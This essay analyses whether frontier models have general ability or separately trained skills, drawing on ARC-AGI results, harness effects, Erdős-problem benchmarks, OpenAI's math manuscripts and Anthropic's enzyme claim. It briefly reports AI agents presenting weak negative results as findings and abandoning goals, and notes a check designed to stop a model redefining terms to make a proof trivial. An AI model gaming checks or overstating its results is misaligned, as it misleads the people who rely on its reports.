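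Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, has asked how far developers can get by putting "an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if it resembles the model's training data. Epoch AI, which quotes the question, doubts that anything prevents developers from doing this in principle. But if training on one task does little to improve performance on others, developers have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, and progress depends on investment continuing to grow.

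Suppose people want 10,000 kinds of task from AI, and the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. Training for the 100 most common kinds would cover 53% of requests, and training for the 1,000 most common would cover 76%. Covering the remaining 24% would require training for the other 9,000 kinds. A model with 76% coverage would look impressively general to most users. But if a job involved ten requests drawn at random, the model would have been trained for all ten only about 7% of the time.

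Any transfer between tasks would improve these figures, and real jobs aren't random draws. Still, the example shows how a model could do well on nearly every benchmark but fall short as an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index, met the organization's standard for an employee. That result fits the sceptical view, but the models may also have broad abilities that are still too unreliable.

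### One common factor, two explanations

Models with high scores on one benchmark usually have high scores on the others, which may seem odd if skills really are separate. Epoch AI measured this pattern using the scores behind its capabilities index. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores from those of similar models. It then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

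The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight on it, and the largest weights were fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for the science questions in GPQA. A model with a high value on this component is good at most things, so Epoch AI calls it general capability.

The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents that use computers or do office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". This component was barely larger than random data would produce. The remaining components were no larger than noise, but there could still be more than two abilities, because this method can't distinguish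 a skill that only one benchmark measures from noise in that benchmark. Filling in missing scores from similar models may also have made the common pattern look stronger.

We would expect a strong first component both in Epoch AI's "deep" world and in the "contingent" world of separately trained skills. Suppose that two skills are unrelated, that developers raise the score on each by 15 points a year, and that individual models differ from the trend by about 8 points, independently for each skill. Across models released evenly over three years, the two scores would have a correlation of about 0.73, only because newer models are better at both.

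Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' spending on specialized training environments is also evidence for the contingent world, though they might buy these environments even if the training transferred well.

Epoch AI suggests separating the two explanations by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of unusual tasks and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders can't be sure which tasks are unusual, because they don't know what developers trained on. People also pay more attention to new benchmarks that the best models fail, which biases the sample. Comparing only models released at about the same time would remove the shared trend in the example above. Developers could run a better test by leaving one kind of task out of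 training, improving the model on everything else, and measuring how much it improved on the omitted kind.

### Predicting success from an ability profile

A model's average score is of little use for predicting which unfamiliar tasks it can do. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to predict a model's success from the demands of each task. The study, led from the University of Cambridge, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its method, ADeLe, rates every task on 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. For each scale, the researchers plot how a model's success changes as the demand rises, and summarize the curve as one ability estimate. The 18 estimates form the model's profile.

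The researchers also train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from a task's demands whether the model will succeed. They report high predictive power on tasks and entire benchmarks that the assessor had not seen. The accuracy of such predictions should be compared with a baseline. If a model succeeds on 90% of tasks, an assessor that always predicts success is right 90% of the time.

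The assessor's accurate predictions show that the 18 scales describe the language model well, but not that the model's skills carry over to tasks unlike its training. The tasks were new to the assessor, but the model may have trained on many like them. The assessor can also be right by predicting that the model will fail.

Researchers could use the scale for unusualness, though, to compare tasks that differ in how unusual they are but make the same demands otherwise. A sharp drop in success on the more unusual tasks would support Ruthenis's template account, and little change would count against it.

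The profiles may already have resolved part of a related dispute about whether models can reason. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), researchers disagreed partly because some used tests that require only basic problem-solving, while others used tests that require advanced logic and abstraction. The same model can pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

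### Puzzles designed to resist preparation

The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI benchmarks to make every task new. In the first two versions, a puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that all follow the same hidden rule, such as moving objects as if gravity were pulling them. The solver has to apply the rule to another grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

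ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organizers' technical report, says that between two and ten members of the public with no special training tried each task, and that at least two of them solved it. This result, often summarized as humans scoring 100%, doesn't mean that an average person would solve every task, since a task that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify.

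Models can now solve most of these puzzles. IntuitionLabs writes that earlier models such as GPT-4 had almost no success and that a system from the company Poetiq reached 54% in December 2025. Poetiq's system uses an existing language model to write a program for each puzzle, run it and fix the errors, which ARC Prize (2025) calls a refinement loop. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. In the annual contest, which uses a private set of puzzles, the best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

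ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring used at launch. For each level that a model completes, the score is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

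up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and later levels carry more weight.

Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes scores hard to interpret. A model that completed every level with twice as many actions as the human would score 25%, the same as a model that matched the human on a quarter of the levels (by weight) and failed the rest. Halving the actions quadruples the score, so a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 can come from finishing the same games in fewer actions.

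These are scores from ARC Prize's own harness, which it uses to compare models from different developers:

| Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December 2026) | 81.2% |

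The figures for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the last figure comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Besides the gains in speed, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The early failures looked much as Ruthenis would have predicted. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as Breakout, then wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

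Later models behaved differently. Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements and invented its own shorthand for tracking them. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This behavior looks a lot like building an understanding of a problem from its details. Ruthenis could reply that the models had learned a template for solving puzzle games, but a template that lets a model discover the rules of a new game is already a fairly general skill.

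### The same model with two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses, and it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, so it may have to work out the same rules again unless those notes are very good. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that it can reuse earlier work.

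ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

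More effort raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. Astra could therefore solve the games even at medium effort. With the Standard harness, it probably used much of the extra thinking to make up for what it lost between moves. The higher-effort runs also cost less, because the model finished in fewer actions.

The harness does not deserve all the credit for Astra's score, contrary to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The evidence comes from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, run with similar settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running it in a harness that retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The model scored 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's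 *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| | ARC Prize's usual harness | Harness that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Most of the gain came from the new model, which accounts for 55 to 62 points, depending on which change we count first. The harness accounts for 31 to 37. The split is approximate because OpenAI ran the 38.3% test itself, and its harness may differ from the Provider Adapter.

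The harness can also make an existing ability look new. In one game, the player turns a bucket and pours paint to copy a picture. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six when its reasoning was retained. Someone comparing only official scores might have credited the next model to solve the game with a new ability, even though GPT-5.6 Sol already had it.

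Chollet considers a harness fair if it uses general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer, but he rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness written by hand for one game. It scored 97.1% on that game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, because the people who wrote the harness had supplied much of the skill.

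By Chollet's standard, 99.9% is a fair estimate of what Astra can do for a customer who uses the right settings. The 62.7% is more useful for comparing companies, but it disadvantages models built to keep their reasoning. Faisal reports a similar gap for later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the Standard harness and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. With an adapter, the difference between the two models falls from about 20 points to less than three.

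### Whether a private test stays unfamiliar

Keeping the puzzles secret prevents models from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train on similar puzzles. There are signs that they did so for the earlier versions of ARC. In the text version of an ARC puzzle, numbers stand for colours. *arc prize 2025 refinement loops drive ai reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the organizers' analysis, says that models used the correct colours without being told which colour each number stood for.

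Very small models show how much practice on this type of puzzle can achieve. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a model with 75 million parameters solved about 76% of the public test puzzles with two attempts each. It was trained from scratch on ARC data alone, so it has no general knowledge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, built a similar model and observes that every concept needed for the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. The test puzzles therefore combine familiar concepts into new rules. Both models did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where Cognizant's scored about 17% and Vakde's 7%.

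This means that a high score on the first version doesn't prove general ability, though large models may not solve the puzzles in the same way. Newman described this problem in an earlier Second Thoughts post, *The AI Progress Paradox*. People assumed that a computer would have to think to play chess, until programs mastered the game without general intelligence.

Developers could have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 too. The Decoder notes that Opus 5, unlike Anthropic's earlier models, was developed after the format became public. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning, but its results on another benchmark suggest a narrower gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as two other leading models, and improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common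 mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, although his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. The most suggestive result is that the model stated the rules before its first move, when it could not yet have learned them by playing. But these are single games, and improvements are difficult to compare across the two benchmarks. Opus 5 scored 20 times as high as Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3, but because of the squared formula, a model could achieve that by completing the same levels with about 22% as many actions.

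A test is most informative about transfer when its format is new to everyone, including developers. In March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored over 90% on ARC-AGI-2, scored only 7.8% in the official harness. Skill at ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles therefore carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-3's games, though the 38.3% score outside the official harness shows that the 7.8% understates the transfer. Designers also choose new formats partly because current models fail at them, so a low score at launch is weaker evidence about models' general ability to handle new tasks.

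Faisal writes that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The organizers could measure transfer better by testing models finished before the format became public, letting them keep their reasoning between moves, and reporting their scores separately from those of later models. If the older models did well, preparation for the format couldn't explain their scores.

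## Trying models on problems nobody has solved

Developers can train a model on puzzles that resemble a benchmark, but the model can't have memorized the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Solving such a problem also shows directly that AI can add to human knowledge. But open problems have no answer key, people seldom settle on the list of questions in advance, and failures often go unreported, so claimed discoveries need different checks from exam scores.

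### Checks for a claimed discovery

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, which are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who lists more than 1,200 of them on his website, called the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to SoylentNews. Bloom had marked a problem "open" if he didn't personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. The literature search was useful, but the model had not solved the problems itself. Experts therefore need to search the literature again after seeing a claimed solution, because knowing the method makes it easier to recognize the same result under another name.

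A problem may also have stayed open because few people tried it. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. When Epoch AI introduced a different set of open problems in *FrontierMath*, it asked how significant the early AI solutions were and how hard people had tried before. A record of failed attempts and partial results by specialists is the best evidence that a problem was hard.

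Terence Tao said in a 2026 lecture that developers announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and seldom publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much a human mathematician steered the model. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) add in *FrontierMath Erdős* that different models rarely attempt the same problems, so nobody knows which model was first able to solve a given problem.

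Ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 show how these checks work. Each came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged failures on other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many.

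GPT-6 Astra produced these results, but it may not have been the first model able to. Thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. Those models had an advantage, since someone had chosen the problem because AI had already solved it. Even so, part of what looked like a new ability in Astra may have already existed in earlier models that nobody had tried on the problem.

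### A fixed list of open problems

Bloom and Adamczewski, who works at Epoch AI, designed a benchmark that deals with most of these concerns in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open, looking for the most interesting and difficult. He required that a human solution to each one would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Mathematicians had already given most of the problems a great deal of attention, so an unnoticed solution in an old paper is less likely than it was for the problems in Weil's announcement.

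The model has to prove each conjecture or its negation in Lean. A separate program checks that the proof establishes exactly the original statement and adds no assumptions. Without this check, the model could redefine a term so that the conjecture became trivially true.

The formal statement also has to match the intended problem. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an agent resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems but unambiguously settled only four problems. For one of the others, the agent disproved the conjecture under one definition of density and proved it under another. In the new benchmark, 50 statements came from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which software had translated into Lean.

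Five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help or internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets or a different harness, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists all its solutions:

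| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All of these attempts together cost over $220,000, while the benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, so the score of five can't be fairly compared with the other models' zeros. The score of two also depends on the budget. Astra disproved problem 1 during the benchmark run, but spent $405 doing so. It could spend that much because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, and Epoch AI had metered the run at the lower prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI later recalculated the costs and left this solution out.

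Two solutions against none would be weak evidence of a difference between models if each model had tried each problem only once. When only one of two equally good models solves each of two problems, the same model solves both half the time. Repeated attempts make the evidence much stronger. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. Excluding the two benchmark successes that drew attention to these problems, it still succeeded eight times out of eight. The other four models tried each problem once and failed every time. Astra was clearly more reliable on these problems, but a single failure on each isn't enough to show that an older model's success rate was close to zero. Epoch AI could test this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol a few dozen attempts at each problem.

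The failures are also less conclusive than they look. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures, about three at each, and solved none. Three failures rule out only success rates above 63% on a given conjecture. Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some mathematical ability. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library.

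According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the 17 appear in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Bloom had fixed the list before that release, so OpenAI could not have chosen the problems to match those its model had solved. The count doesn't show how many attempts the solutions took.

### What the five solutions contain

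Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6, 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The smallest fraction anyone had achieved for large sets was about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes.

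Dickens had noted that almost all AI proofs were counterexamples, but that description fits problem 74 only loosely. The problem concerns infinite networks of points and lines, and the number of colours needed so that no two connected points have the same colour. Suppose that, in any part of the network with n points, two colours would be enough after removing at most f(n) lines. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grew. Astra's counterexample is a function f that grows so slowly that three colours are always enough, and proving this took an argument about every possible network. The solutions to problems 126, 548 and 571 are positive proofs.

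It is less clear whether the solutions contain new methods. Bloom expected that a solution to one of the 68 problems would very probably contain important new ideas, but allowed that some might be surprisingly simple. He and Adamczewski point out that a small, overlooked change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem. They describe the argument for problem 74 as elementary. For problem 1, Astra used linear algebra to build a sequence of matrices, and Bloom found it more natural to rewrite the argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points). Bloom and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly digested the proofs, so any verdict on their originality is provisional.

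The model gave different arguments for the same problem, which is some evidence that it was not reproducing an obscure paper. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. If the model had been reproducing one existing solution, it would probably have given much the same argument each time.

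### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organized into 372 families of related results. This time it also disclosed how many problems it had posed. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts the number at roughly 4,000. If each family addresses one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing, though some of these results are partial progress rather than full solutions.

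The 9% is hard to interpret without seeing the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has called on OpenAI to publish them. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the solved questions itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't comment. Posing a good question would be an achievement of its own, but answering one that nobody had asked doesn't show that the model can solve problems that people have tried and failed to solve.

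About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. For these, the remaining doubts are about the statement and its importance. People need to check the rest, and some of those have already turned out to be wrong. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated its argument and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the problems. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, because few people could have read the others in a day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, with possibly serious errors in some.

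Other mathematicians disagreed about the quality of the manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper solving one of his favourite problems but couldn't understand it. Michael Douglas of Harvard took the most favourable view and said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

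A badly written proof may still be correct, and these reactions are weak evidence of whether the methods are new. The best place to look for new methods would be the most famous claims, which include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* noted at the time that mathematicians had not confirmed these claims, and that review of major results takes months or years. An independent group of mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release, but Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports the group's statement that this did not amount to validating the results.

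OpenAI says that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If so, people supplied very little beyond the question. But OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and a prompt can contain a lot of mathematical advice. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's view that such claims remain unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

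The question of human ideas had become contentious a month earlier, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the effort used a large swarm of agents. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. A Lean proof can't settle such a dispute, because it shows that an argument is valid but not where it came from.

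### An enzyme system in viruses

A similar dispute arose in biology. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Its DNA contains short repeated sequences, and the new system has a similar pattern.

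Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a series of repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. According to Anthropic, its researchers gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue.

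Anthropic doesn't claim that the enzyme itself was new. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, earlier studies had identified it, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein. Anthropic called this system ART.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports him saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified RNA molecules associated with them more than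 a year before the announcement. The group had used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its agents found on their own. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and worries that they became training data for later models.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre's work was unpublished, so both sides could be telling the truth. Claude would then have independently found something that a specialist group already knew, which would not be a first but would still be good evidence of what the agents can do. But if the drafts reached the model through its training data, the agents may only have recognized what Mestre had described.

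The overlap doesn't show which of these happened, since two groups studying the same enzymes would have good reason to use the same data. An independent auditor could search Claude's training data for distinctive passages from the drafts. Anthropic could also repeat the original search with a model that finished training before Mestre's group identified the RNA molecules. If that model found the system, the drafts could not explain its success on that point. If it failed, that might only mean that the older model was weaker.

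The importance of ART is also uncertain. So far, the agents have found something worth investigating, but nobody knows its function. Other scientists have not reviewed the results, and a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

### Open-ended AI research

In AI research, a good answer often can't be reduced to a proof or a pattern in a database. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent received each paper's research question but not its methods or findings. Each paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.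 This design rules out a memorized answer and ensures that the reviewers are experts on the problem.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each paper, $3,000 for model use, separate credits for experiments, and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial ideas were close to those of the human authors, and the first paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest grade in any category. But the agents then tested their hypotheses on small hand-built or synthetic datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished having spent less than half of their budget for using the model.

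The agents received useful criticism but couldn't turn it into better research. They had other AI systems review their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and didn't redesign the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or harness caused them. Still, three runs on two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail three times in a row one time in eight. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

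The authors also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Acceptance decisions are noisy even without such biases. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The rejections alone would therefore be weak evidence, but the agents' logs support them by directly showing the abandoned goals and unspent budgets.

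Agents have done better on some AI research tasks. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human results at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weak models to train stronger ones. Those tasks have a fixed metric, so an agent can try a change, measure the result and keep whatever works. An agent has no such metric when it has to choose which experiment would answer a question.

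### How much cheap checking explains

Models have gone furthest beyond earlier work in mathematics, where a finished Lean proof takes almost no effort to check. In biology, the agents searched for 21 hours, but people had to do the laboratory work, and the system's function is still unknown. The agents failed at open-ended AI research, where experts may need days to judge one paper.

Easy checking can help models in both training and use. RLVR depends on it, and an agent with access to Lean can keep revising a proof until it passes. But easy checking also affects which successes we hear about. If models were equally good at mathematics and biology, mathematicians would still confirm more of the models' discoveries in the first few months than biologists would. The difference in reported successes between fields therefore probably exaggerates the difference in ability.

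The contrast within AI research is better evidence, because it compares agents in the same field with and without a metric to improve. The tasks still differ in other ways. An open-ended project requires more decisions, and an early mistake can waste several days. An experiment could give agents the same research question twice, once as an open question and once with a metric that the original authors chose. If the agents succeeded only with the metric, the authors' choice of what to measure would account for much of the difference.

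An easy way to check answers doesn't guarantee that a model will find them. Astra had such a check for all 68 Erdős conjectures and failed to solve 63 of them, even with extra attempts. Models can also solve some problems without an automatic check. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project that tested AI systems on ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but never published. The systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and expert referees gave at least one system a passing grade on seven of the ten. The systems may have used skills they learned on problems with automatic checks.

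A sceptic can reasonably reply that people did much of the work by stating a precise question. The mathematician Daniel Litt writes that finding the right statements to prove is often much harder than proving them. The Erdős benchmark doesn't test this skill because it supplies the questions. Anthropic's enzyme search is the developers' best counterexample, because the agents had to decide which of 200,000 genes to investigate. But it supports the developers' case only if Claude recognized the pattern without the help of Mestre's drafts.
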